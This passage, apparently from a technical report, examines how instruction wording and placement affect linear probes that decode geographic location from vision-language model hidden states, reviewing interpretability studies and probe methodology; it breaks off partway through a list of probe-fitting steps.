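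Every description came with the same request, so the low probe error near the final layer isn't evidence that the request was responsible. Comparing the models with and without fine-tuning is more informative. Both received the same request, but the probes made larger errors without fine-tuning, so an explicit request doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned where the places are.

The probe's test descriptions also came from the models' fine-tuning data, so some of the low error may reflect memory of particular listings. A fairer test of the request's effect would use the same fine-tuned model and descriptions but ask about something else, such as how expensive the area is.

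### Do more explicit instructions help more?

In Locatelli and colleagues' experiment, more explicit questions tended to give a higher R², but the experiment compared three questions with one wording each. If explicitness made no difference, the three scores would still fall in the expected order one time in six. Testing more models with the same wordings makes the result more reliable for those wordings, but it can't show that explicitness, rather than some other difference between them, explains the scores.

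The request for coordinates is more explicit than "Where is this photo?", but it is also longer, it prescribes a format, and it names the very quantities that the probe predicts. The first two are easy to match with a longer version of the vaguer question. To deal with the third, a researcher could train one probe for coordinates and another for the country, and use both with each question:

| Question | Coordinates probe | Country probe |
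|---|---|---|
| Request for coordinates | higher under both explanations | higher if explicitness matters most |
| Request for the country | lower under both explanations | higher if the match with the probe matters most |

The two explanations lead to different predictions only for the country probe. If that probe also performs better when the prompt asks for coordinates, the more demanding question probably makes the model extract more geographic information. If it performs better when the prompt asks for the country, each question mainly strengthens information about the property it asks for.

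The layer at which a difference appears would also help explain it. Going by Yu and Lee's stages, an advantage that appears only after about layer 15 in LLaVA-1.5 could reflect the form of the answer, but it would be harder to explain that way if it were already present in the middle layers.

On current evidence, asking for the location probably makes it easier to decode in some instruction-tuned VLMs, at least from the last token. It is much less certain that more explicit questions make the location easier to decode than less explicit ones, and the text-only results give little reason to expect this in general.

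### How many paraphrases a fair test needs

Since replacing a single verb can noticeably change the middle layers, one wording per kind of question is not enough. Yu and Lee tried two changes of wording, and Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy used five prompts per task. There is no standard number of wordings, but simple statistics give a rough guide.

Suppose a researcher writes $k$ requests for the location and $k$ off-topic questions, and every request gets a higher R² than every off-topic question. If the kind of question made no difference, the probability of complete separation in either direction would be 2 divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $2k$ questions. That is 10% for three wordings of each kind, 2.9% for four and 0.8% for five. The usual 5% threshold therefore requires at least four wordings of each kind, and four are enough only if the two groups' R² values don't overlap.

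Smaller effects need more wordings. If $s$ is the standard deviation of R² between wordings of the same kind, and $d$ is the true difference between the two kinds, the number of wordings needed for each kind is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold, though the actual chance is slightly lower when $n$ is small. If wordings of the same kind typically differ by 0.03, detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about six wordings of each kind, and detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 36. The minimum of four would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as Qwen's. Five wordings of each kind should therefore be enough to tell whether asking for the location works better than asking about something else, but ranking two requests for the location could easily take dozens.

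Adding photos doesn't solve this problem. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested significance by repeatedly resampling the test texts. Their toxicity test had 64,000 comments, enough to make even BERT's gain of less than half a point from random words statistically significant. Such a result means that the same prompts would probably give a similar difference on other comments, but other prompts might not, so the calculation also has to include the variation between wordings.

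It also helps to write all the wordings before looking at any scores and to report the result for each one. A researcher who tries ten questions about location and reports only the highest-scoring one will overstate the effect, even with a good off-topic control.

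## Choosing the token to read when the instruction follows the image

A probe reads the hidden state at a chosen token, and its score for the same photo and question can be high at one token and low at another. Most VLMs place the image before the instruction. This order limits which tokens the instruction can affect, and therefore what we can conclude from the score at each token.

### Why a later instruction cannot change the image tokens

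Suppose the input consists of $n$ image tokens followed by an instruction. Before the first layer, each image token's vector depends only on the photo. In the first layer, causal attention lets token $i$ draw on tokens 1 to $i$ and no others, and the feed-forward module works on each token separately. The state of image token $i$ after this layer therefore still depends only on the photo. The second layer does the same with the states it receives, and so does every layer after it:

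$$h_i^{\ell} = F_{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right), \qquad i \le n$$

No instruction token appears on the right-hand side at any layer, so the image-token states are the same whatever the instruction is. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?* that the model's answer doesn't change them either, because it comes even later in the sequence.

This argument holds only if any text before the image, such as a system prompt, stays the same. A researcher can check this by running the same photo with two different instructions and subtracting one set of image-token states from the other. If the difference is larger than rounding error, the software has probably put some of the instruction before the image, or the model's attention is not fully causal.

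By contrast, when the text is the same for every photo, the final token gets all its information about the photo through attention, either directly from the image tokens or through the text tokens in between. The feed-forward modules may then add to this information, for example by supplying the country of a recognised landmark.

When a request for the location raises R² at the final token, the model has retrieved the location from the image tokens or computed it at the later tokens. The request does not affect any decay in the image tokens.

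The final token's score is also weak evidence of what the late image tokens contain. Attention could copy the location from the image tokens to the final token at layer 12, and the image tokens could then lose it by layer 25 without affecting the copy.

### Adding a question also changes the token

The causal argument also makes it possible to say how much the change of token matters in Locatelli and colleagues' comparison.

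Let $v$ be the last image token and $q$ the last token of the question. Suppose the input without text ends at $v$. The gap between the two conditions can then be split into two parts:

$$R^2_{q,\,\text{question}} - R^2_{v,\,\text{none}} = \left(R^2_{q,\,\text{question}} - R^2_{v,\,\text{question}}\right) + \left(R^2_{v,\,\text{question}} - R^2_{v,\,\text{none}}\right)$$

The second bracket compares the same image token with and without a later question, so it is exactly zero if the probes use the same photos and settings. The entire gap is therefore a difference between two tokens, and a researcher could measure both in a single run with the question. The same holds if the input without text ends with a marker that closes the image, because that marker also comes before the question.

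The last image token and the final text token are likely to give different scores even if the question has nothing to do with location. In LLaVA-1.5, the last image token belongs to the patch in the bottom right corner of the photo, which often shows pavement or grass. The vision encoder mixes in information from the rest of the photo, but nothing makes this token a good summary of it. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final text token, so training rewards it for gathering useful information there.

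### Ending every input with the same tokens

The remedy is to end every input, including the one without an instruction, with the same neutral tokens and to probe the last of them. In chat models, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is usually a suitable ending, and Yu and Lee used it. For a model without such a marker, the word "Answer:" would do. The ending shouldn't mention places or prescribe a format for the answer.

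Reading at the shared ending gives the model the same opportunity in every condition to collect information after it has processed the image. A chat model that receives only a photo will often describe it, so the condition without an instruction isn't a blank baseline. It compares locating a photo with the model's default behavior. A longer instruction also moves the shared ending further from the image, so an off-topic question of similar length is still needed.

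A shared ending makes the conditions comparable, but it doesn't locate the information. For that, the researcher needs separate probes for the image tokens, the instruction and the final token. Here is an invented set of R² values from one late layer:

| Token | No instruction | Question about the sky | Request for the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, averaged | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Last word of the instruction | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |
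| Final token, the same in every input | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The first row has to be constant, so any variation in it would point to a software error. In this example, the image tokens in the late layers still contain a good deal of information about location in every condition. The low scores at the final token without a request mean that the model didn't move this information there in a form the probe can read, so it would be wrong to call them evidence of "loss".

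Suppose instead that the first row were 0.05 throughout and the others stayed the same. The location would be nearly unreadable from the image tokens in late layers, and the request would have caused the model to keep a readable version at the later tokens. We could fairly say that the model as a whole retained the location because of the instruction, although no single token did.

The final token can score higher than the image tokens because it can collect information from many patches and from earlier layers, and the model can add knowledge from training. Averaging over the image tokens may also hide small details, because a road sign that covers two of 576 patches contributes very little to the average. Probing some individual patches as well as the average would reduce this risk.

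### What image tokens contain at different depths

Published measurements of image tokens give some idea of what happens to the information in them as depth increases, but they cover scene category and position in the image better than geographic location.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, studied how LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B infer scene category from single objects. They cut objects out of photos, placed each one on a grey background, and asked the models which of eight scene categories, such as kitchen, forest or coast, it came from. LLaVA chose the right scene for 58.6% of the objects and InternVL for 53.4%, compared with about 96 to 97% for the full photos.

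To test whether the image tokens contained information about the scene, they multiplied each patch's state by the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into word scores. They averaged the three highest patch scores for the correct scene word, then measured how well this average distinguished the objects for which the model answered correctly from the others.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.67 in LLaVA and 0.63 in InternVL at the first layer, and rose to about 0.81 and 0.79 in the middle to late layers. It was statistically significant in nearly every layer. The image tokens therefore contain scene-related information through most of the network, with no sign that it disappears before the last third.

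The AUC measures how well the strength of the correct scene in the patches separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas a probe score measures how well the scene can be decoded. If every patch set contained the correct scene equally strongly, the scene would be perfectly decodable, but the AUC would still be 0.5.

LLaVA answered the indoor-or-outdoor question correctly for 93.8% of the isolated objects, but the AUC for "indoor" and "outdoor" stayed below chance until the last few layers. In InternVL, it rose from near chance to 0.85 around layers 25 to 28 and then declined. Vilas and colleagues conclude that LLaVA works out the category through a different mechanism. That may be right, but a state that favours the word "kitchen" already contains the information that the scene is indoors, so a trained probe might well find that information even where the word "indoor" does not score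 highly.

Information about position in the image follows a different pattern. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) trained separate linear classifiers for each layer to predict each image token's row and column from its state. They trained the classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photos and tested them on 10,000.

In the vision encoders, position was easy to decode in the early layers and had largely vanished by the last ones. In the language models, it started low and rose quickly:

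| Model | Layer with the best position score | Layers in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7 | 36 |

The rise shows that a low score is not necessarily permanent. The language model receives the patches as a single sequence of tokens and apparently reconstructs much of the grid from their order and from strong signals at the four corners of the image.

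A model can still depend on the image tokens after the peaks, when position is harder to decode. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to an object's patches, four layers at a time, while the model named objects or gave the coordinates of a box around one. In the LLaVA models, this reduced performance most in the early to middle layers and hardly at all in the later ones. In InternVL, it reduced performance most in the middle to later layers, well after layer 7, where position was easiest to decode.

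If R² for geographic location, measured at the image tokens, peaks and then falls in later layers, it will fall the same way whatever question follows the image. Whether the fall matters depends on whether the model has already moved the location information to other tokens.

### When text tokens take up image information

Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the question off from the image in LLaVA did the most damage in the earliest layers, with a smaller effect around layer 10. When they separately blocked the patches inside and outside the object the question was about, most of the damage in the earliest layers came from blocking the patches outside it, while around layer 10 it came mainly from blocking the object itself. They take this to mean that the question tokens first receive a general impression of the image and then the relevant details.

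The first half of this account is open to doubt. Attention weights sum to one, so blocking the image tokens shifts their weight to other tokens. This shift can disturb the calculation and make an answer worse even if the blocked connection carried no useful image information.

In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated these effects with a method they call attention merging. They kept the total attention weight from the text tokens to the image the same, but directed all of it to one randomly chosen image token. This preserves the balance between image and text while removing nearly all the image's detail. On GQA, a collection of questions about everyday photos that Zhang and colleagues also drew from, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 61.95% correctly without any intervention.

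| Layers affected | Accuracy with image tokens blocked | Accuracy with attention merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| Middle layers | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In the early layers, merging removed nearly all of the damage. It did not help in the middle layers, so the model depends on the content of particular patches there. Blocking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered accuracy to 54.09%, while blocking the 10% with the least attention made almost no difference.

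Fan and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that image and text develop independently in the early layers. Each image token may already contain rough information about the whole photo when it leaves the vision encoder, and later layers can still transfer whatever the early ones didn't. Using probes on the same LLaVA model, Yu and Lee found that information about a dog's breed enters the last token within the first four layers. Some image information therefore arrives early, but the model can usually answer without this early transfer.

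Both studies found that the middle layers matter, and so did a study of a much larger model. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers, to describe 80 photos. They blocked different connections and compared the objects in each new description with those in the original. The score was again F1, with the objects in the original description as the correct answers. Another language model matched the objects, and its matches agreed with human judgments 95% of the time.

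When the answer tokens could not attend to the image, F1 was still 0.4, although their only visual information was what the tokens of "describe the image" had already taken up. From this, the model could describe a cat in a sink, but it missed the tap and the toothpaste. When the instruction tokens could not attend to the image but the answer tokens could, F1 fell to zero, and the model often apologised and said that it had no access to an image. It may have failed to detect that there was an image, as well as lacking information about its content.

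When other tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the descriptions had an F1 between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the score of roughly 0.8 for nearly intact descriptions. Blocking attention to the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the descriptions. In this model, the transfer of image information to other tokens is mostly complete halfway through, and the last third of the layers adds little.

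Another of their experiments comes closer to geographic location. They ran the model with the instruction "describe the image", saved the states of the instruction tokens and some of the image tokens, and then asked yes-or-no questions without giving it the full image again. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Information available for the new question | Scene questions | Landmark questions | Average of ten tasks |
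|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 83.5% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Instruction tokens only | 73.5% | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Instruction tokens and the 5% of image tokens with most attention | 83.0% | 78.9% | 81.5% |

With only the instruction tokens, accuracy fell by 10 points for scenes and by more than 25 for landmarks. A request for a description seems to move information about the type of place into the text tokens more reliably than information about which place it is, even though the image tokens contain enough to identify it. The landmark score would probably have been higher if the original instruction had asked for the location. Kaduri and colleagues did not try this, but it would be a good test because the image-token states would be the same under both instructions.

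### The route can change with the photos and the prompt

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that image information often does not pass through the instruction. A researcher therefore cannot always concentrate only on the instruction tokens. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the main experiments on InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

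They gave the model pairs of images with the same question but different answers. During the run on the first image, they replaced the states of all text tokens except the final one with those from the run on the second image. If the answer changed to fit the second image, the model was relying on the text tokens, and if it still fit the first, the final token was getting information directly from the image tokens. The table gives the share of answers that changed to fit the second image when they replaced the states in all layers.

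| Task | Coloured shapes | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of an object in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The model therefore named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but worked out relative positions through the text tokens. Which route it used for an object's position in the image depended on the source of the pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model has to find the object first in a crowded photo, but not when the picture shows a single shape on an empty background.

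The prompt can also change how image information reaches the final token. With an open question, object names reached it directly. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens became important as well. Paraphrases that kept the task and answer format did not have this effect. The effect of listing answers may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct route, since half of their question types named the options, as in "wood or metal?".

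The tasks did not include geographic location. Recognising the Eiffel Tower is similar to naming an object, so for landmarks, "Where is this photo?" might use the direct route from the image to the final token. A street scene, where the model has to combine the road markings with the vegetation, might depend more on the text tokens. Giving the model a list of countries to choose from could also change the route. A probe that reads only the instruction tokens could miss location information that takes the direct route.

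A successful probe at the instruction tokens can also be misleading about which tokens the model normally reads to answer. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted text-token states from a run with the real image. The model then correctly named 81.9% of the objects in photos with the open question and 99.3% with listed answers. So the text tokens contained the object's identity even with the open question, for which the model normally reads the image tokens.

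Blocking connections can mislead in the opposite direction. Stopping the final token from attending to the image did not reduce accuracy at naming objects, even though the model normally uses this route, because the model used the copy at the text tokens instead. If blocking a connection does no damage, the model can manage without that connection but may still normally use it.

### How much late-layer information has moved from the image?

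Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure the transfer directly in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, with the same six types of question that Zhang and colleagues used. For every layer, they averaged the image tokens into one vector $V$ and the question tokens into another, $L$. They then estimated how much the two vectors reveal about the model's score for the correct answer, $Y$, and divided the total into four parts:

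$$I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information that both vectors contain. $U_V$ is available only from the image tokens, $U_L$ only from the question tokens, and the synergy $S$ only from the two together.

The image-only part was highest at the start of the language model and then declined. The question-only part rose steeply from about layer 19. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it made up about 82% of the total, and the image-only part about 6%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual information being converted into language. They report synergy below 2% in their abstract, but their table shows about 6% on average and more than 2% for each of the six question types.

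The low image-only share at the end is unsurprising, because the model doesn't use the image tokens after the last layer. The high question-only share is harder to interpret, because it measures where the information is at that layer, and some of that information may have been in the question from the start. For example, without the photo, one can guess something about the likely answer to "Is the door wood or metal?" and about the model's confidence in it.

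Wu and colleagues' own intervention makes this a serious problem. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they blocked the question tokens from attending to the image tokens in all 32 layers, which should leave the question tokens with little or no information about the image. Yet by the figures in their table, the question-only share changed by less than one percentage point for every type of question. Most of that share therefore can't be visual information that the question tokens got by attending to the image tokens. Wu and colleagues emphasise other changes, such as an 18% rise in the image-only part for questions about spatial relations, but that part rose only from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, out of a total of more than 23.

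The estimates also depend on several approximations, including averaging tokens and compressing the vectors before the calculation. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. For one type of yes-or-no question, the total is 13.6 bits, although the answer can contain at most one bit. The total can exceed one bit only because the target is a continuous score, so these figures are not amounts of information about the answer in the ordinary sense.

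A geolocation version of this analysis could avoid the main difficulty by using the same request for every photo and the true coordinates as the target. The request would then contain no information about any particular location, so any information about the coordinates in the question tokens would have to come from the photo or from knowledge the photo activated in the model.

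## When the instruction comes before the image

If the question comes before the photo, every image token can attend to the question. The image-token states, which are the same for all questions in the usual order, can then vary with the question.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of a living room in which football is on television and a cat is asleep. They asked either what sport was on or what the cat was doing, and compared each image token's states under the two questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was exactly 1.000 in every layer when the image came first, but when the question came first it fell with depth, reaching 0.825 at the last layer.

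Compared with the image alone, the two questions shifted the image tokens by nearly the same vector, and only about 5% of the shift was specific to one question. That figure comes from a single image, but it makes an off-topic question especially useful as a control when the instruction comes first.

### A mark on the object in question

Song and colleagues studied what the question-specific part of the change contains in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each picture showed three objects, each with its own colour and shape, chosen from six colours and six shapes. Every object filled a 4-by-4 block of patches, so the researchers knew exactly which image tokens belonged to it.

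The experiment used three kinds of question. Counting questions asked how many shapes had a certain colour or form, yes-or-no questions asked whether the picture contained such a shape, and spatial questions asked what was above, below, left or right of a named object. For each kind of question and each layer, a separate probe was trained on the joined states of an object's 16 tokens to predict whether the question was about that object. In all three tasks, the probes were most accurate in the middle to late layers.

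In the counting and yes-or-no tasks, the probe might detect only a match between a word and a patch, such as "red" in the question and red in the picture. The spatial task rules this out because the question "What shapes are above the green square?" mentions only the square, which the team left out of the comparison. To tell the other two objects apart, the model has to work out which one is above the square, and the result has to reach that object's image tokens.

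Accuracy stayed at chance with all three control texts: an empty text, a caption listing all three objects in the picture, and a caption listing three objects that were not in it. These controls show little more than that the labels can't be predicted from the pictures alone. Whether an object counts as "asked about" depends on the question, so without the question no probe can do better than chance. Song and colleagues also conclude that merely mentioning an object doesn't cause the change, but the accurate caption can't show this because it mentions all three objects equally. A caption that names only one of them would be a better test.

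### Adding and removing the mark

To test whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's states with and without a question about it, and scaled the result to length one. They then added this reference vector to the tokens of an object the question was not about, or subtracted it from the tokens of the object the question was about.

They tested this on 1,000 pictures per task for which the model's original answer was correct. The results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

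| Task | Accuracy without intervention | Intended change in the answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 94% | from 1 to 0, or from 1 to 2 | about 60% |
| Yes or no | 89% | from yes to no, or from no to yes | close to 100% |
| Spatial | 99% | from one object to another | close to 100% |

Random vectors did worse, but large ones sometimes turned a 1 into a 0 or a "yes" into a "no", presumably because the model can no longer detect an object once its tokens are damaged enough. The team therefore used the reference vectors only at strengths below those at which random vectors began to change answers. Damage is thus unlikely to explain the success rates.

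A vector from one task usually worked in the other two, although the spatial vector transferred poorly to counting. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 photos of everyday objects. When the model had to name the object to the left of a bottle, for example, the intervention made it name a wine glass on the other side. So the mark seems to mean something fairly general, like "this object matters for the question". The lower success rate for counting suggests that the model also relies on something else to count, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

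InternVL3-8B gave similar results. For Qwen, the team had built some of the vectors from negated questions, such as "How many not circle shapes?". They left these questions out for InternVL3 because including them made the counting and yes-or-no vectors work poorly.

### Measuring how strongly a token represents "red"

The second finding is about the attributes of an object, such as its colour. To measure how strongly image tokens represent an attribute, Song and colleagues used concept vectors. The concept vector for red is the average state of all red objects minus the average state of all objects, scaled to length one:

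$$v_{\text{red}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{red}} - \mu_{\text{all}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{red}} - \mu_{\text{all}} \rVert}$$

The projection of a token's state $h$ onto this vector is the dot product $h \cdot v_{\text{red}}$. A higher projection means the state lies further in the direction that distinguishes red objects from the rest. The team calculated a separate concept vector for each of the 16 patches in an object and averaged the 16 projections. They computed the concept vectors from average states over 1,000 pictures without any text.

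Here is an example in which each state has two numbers. If red objects average (4, 1) and all objects average (1, −3), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). An object with the state (3, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. If a question about colour changes the state to (4, 3), the projection rises to 4.8, and the model represents "red" more strongly. A change of (−4, 3) would be much larger but would not affect the projection, because the projection reflects only changes along the concept vector.

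### Late layers amplify what the question is about

The instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" raised projections onto each object's own shape compared with a plain description of the picture. The same instruction about colour raised projections onto each object's own colour, though the effect was weaker.

Amplification also occurred when the question named neither attribute. In pictures of two overlapping objects, asking the model to describe the one in front or the one behind raised the projections onto that object's colour and shape. In the spatial task, the object asked about had higher projections onto its attributes starting in the late layers, but the mark on the object became decodable several layers earlier. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then sharpens its attributes.

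They also report that the instruction about shape lowered projections onto shapes that were not in the picture, which they interpret as active suppression. Much of this could follow from how they define the concept vectors. If the six shapes are equally common, their concept vectors, which are differences from the overall average, add up to zero. A state that moves towards one of them therefore moves away from the other five on average, even without active suppression. The same arithmetic would explain why projections onto absent colours rose when the projection onto the true colour fell.

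In another analysis, which doesn't depend on concept vectors, they made 36 pictures of single objects and compared the image tokens of every pair of pictures under a question about shape and a question about colour. In layers 16 to 22 of Qwen's 28, the shape question mostly made objects of different shapes less similar, while objects of the same shape stayed as similar as before or became more so. The colour question had a weaker effect, which appeared around layers 25 to 28. These results support the claim that the question changes which differences between objects stand out.

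### Freezing an object's tokens

If late amplification contributes to the answer, preventing it should make the model less confident. Song and colleagues tested this in the spatial task by freezing the tokens of the object in question, keeping their state fixed from a chosen layer onwards. They measured confidence as the logit of the correct object's colour minus the logit of the other object's colour, and did the same for shape.

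Freezing lowered the model's confidence whichever layer it started from, including the last few, so the late updates to these tokens contribute to the answer. But freezing stops all updates, not only those that amplify an attribute, and it leaves the later layers with states they would not normally receive. Freezing the other object's tokens for comparison would show how much of the drop comes from this disturbance. Confidence can also drop without the answer changing.

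A more targeted test added or subtracted the concept vector for a colour or shape at layers 20, 22 and 24. Doing this at the image tokens of the object in question changed the model's confidence much more than doing it at those of the other object. The model therefore still uses information from the relevant image tokens in the last third of its layers.

This seems to contradict the image-first experiments on LLaVA and InternVL2, in which late layers hardly needed the image tokens. The order of the input may explain the difference. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the final token of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to either the question or the image, in all layers, on 250 yes-or-no items:

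| What the final token could not attend to | Change in accuracy, image first | Change in accuracy, question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question | −5.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Image | 0.0 points | −9.6 points |

Question tokens can collect image information and pass it on only if they come after the image. When the question comes first, the final token depends on the image tokens directly. The model answered fewer than 60% of these items correctly in either order, so a fall of 9.6 points is enough to bring it down to chance.

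### Text that contains a hint

A prompt can tell the model what to look for, as a question does, or give it information about the picture. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested the second kind on LLaVA-OneVision 7B in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They performed three tasks using the value vectors of the image tokens, which are what other tokens receive when they attend to the image.

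The first task was to find the object that a phrase describes, and the relevant text was a caption of the picture. The second was to match points on two pictures of the same kind of object, such as the left ears of two cats, and the text named the kind of object. The third was to divide street scenes into regions such as road and sky, and the text gave the time of day and the type of road. For comparison, the team used a random sentence about croissants and tea, and texts that named the wrong object or the wrong kind of scene. Higher scores are better.

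| Text before the image | Described object | Matching points | City streets by day | Highways at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Random | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Incorrect | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

The relevant text helped in every column, and the incorrect text did the most harm wherever the team tried it, so the content of the text matters. However, three of the four gains are below one point. The team tested only one random sentence and reported no error estimates, so gains that small could partly reflect the choice of wording. The fourth gain, 4.8 points on night-time highways, is much harder to explain that way.

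These texts are hints, which a geolocation experiment has to avoid. If "This photo is from Peru" came before the photo, a probe could find Peru in the image tokens because the model had copied it from the text. The question "Where is this photo?" avoids this problem because it is the same for every photo.

Liu and colleagues found that when no text came before the image, the value vectors became better at dividing it into regions over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, then much worse. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-VL and a third model. For the tests with added text, they appear to report only the best result from any layer, so we can't tell whether relevant text slows the decline in late layers.

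### Better-informed image tokens, worse answers

Most of the models that researchers have tested answer worse when the question comes before the image, although one would expect knowing the question in advance to help. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two orders on multiple-choice questions, including those in the MMStar benchmark. Abhinandan and colleagues used NaturalBench, which groups two images with two questions and gives credit only if the model gets all four combinations right.

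| Model | Benchmark | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9% | 44.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 27.7% | 10.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | NaturalBench | 35.5% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | NaturalBench | 22.6% | 23.2% |

InternVL2-8B scored 29.2% on MMStar with no image. Measured against that baseline, it got only about a fifth of the usual benefit from seeing the picture when the question came first. LLaVA-1.5's attention mechanism can process a question that comes first, but the model answered "Yes" to everything. Gemma 3 was the exception. It was the largest model in the comparison and the only one whose image tokens can attend to each other in both directions. Abhinandan and colleagues can't say which of these differences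 matters.

The table includes both models that Song and colleagues studied. With the question first, they answered simple questions about coloured shapes almost perfectly but lost a good deal of accuracy on harder ones. The mark and the amplification are therefore real effects, but they occur in an arrangement that suits these models badly.

Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the loss to the distance between the question and the answer. On items that the model got wrong only when the question came first, the final token attended less than half as much to the question, with hundreds of image tokens in between. Gupta and Gandelsman instead replaced the final token's state in a question-first run with its state from an image-first run. In InternVL2-8B, this had little effect before layer 17 but corrected many of the errors from about layers 18 to 20 onwards. They conclude that the failure arises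 in a narrow band of middle layers. However, the same result would appear if the image-first run had already computed its answer by then, because replacing the state would copy that answer into the question-first run and correct its errors.

Asking the question both before and after the image still lets the question change the image tokens, and also puts a copy of it near the answer. On NaturalBench, repeating the question brought Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B back to about their image-first accuracy or slightly above it, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 19.1%.

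### Earlier models that read the instruction sooner

Some older VLMs let the instruction affect how the image was represented before either reached the language model. They used a resampler, a small network that condenses the vision encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the instruction to the resampler as well as to the language model. The resampler's learned query vectors attend to both the instruction and the encoder's output, so the image vectors depend on the instruction regardless of whether the language model receives the image or the instruction first. When the resampler did not receive the instruction, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.4% on science questions with pictures and from 48.4% to 45.9% on questions about everyday photos.

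Reading the text early doesn't guarantee that the requested information survives. In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) gave InstructBLIP's resampler and that of its predecessor, BLIP-2, a phrase describing an object. They then trained a linear probe to predict the object's position in the image from the resampler's output. InstructBLIP's resampler scored 19.9 and BLIP-2's 30.3. Training the resampler together with the probe raised the scores to 69.3 and 71.7. The condensed vectors could hold the position, but the original training had not led the resamplers to encode it in a form that a linear probe could read.

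### What this suggests about geographic location

Neither Song and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured geographic location, which differs in important ways from what they did measure. Song and colleagues tested only shape and colour, and derived all their vectors from synthetic pictures. An object's colour is visible in its patches, but the model usually has to infer location from several clues across the whole photo. A request for the location might therefore mark the patches that show a road sign or a type of roof, but the mark would indicate only that these patches matter, not what the latitude is.

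Amplification is more relevant, because it occurs in late layers. If it extends to geography, a request for the location should strengthen whatever the image tokens encode about it. This would not necessarily raise a probe's R². Take a single direction in the hidden state that equals $s$ times the latitude plus unrelated variation. If latitude has a variance of 1 and the unrelated variation has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the best linear prediction from this direction has

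$$R^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When $s$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, R² is 0.5. An instruction that doubles only $s$ raises R² to 0.8, while one that doubles both leaves it at 0.5, even though the projection grows. Measuring projections therefore can't replace fitting a separate probe for each instruction.

One experiment would put either a request for the location or an off-topic question before each photo, and the same request for the location after it. The text after the photo gives the model a usable question in both conditions and can't affect the image tokens, so any difference in R² at those tokens would come from the text before the photo. Concept vectors could supplement the probes. The vector for Japan would be the average state for photos from Japan minus the average for all photos, with other countries as the control. The photos would need to show similar scenes, or the vector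 might mostly represent temples and narrow streets.

If R² in the late layers were higher when the request came before the image than when the off-topic question did, the request would have made the location easier to decode from the image tokens themselves.

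## Fitting the probe and reading its score

Researchers usually compare instructions by comparing R² values. These values depend on what the hidden states contain and on how the researcher splits the photos and fits the probe.

### From hidden states to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once for each photo and instruction, and save the hidden state at the chosen token after every layer. For each layer and instruction, stack the states into a matrix $A$ with one row per photo and one column per dimension.
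2. Split the photos into a training set and a test set, with the same split for every instruction.
3. Choose a penalty on large weights, using only the training photos.
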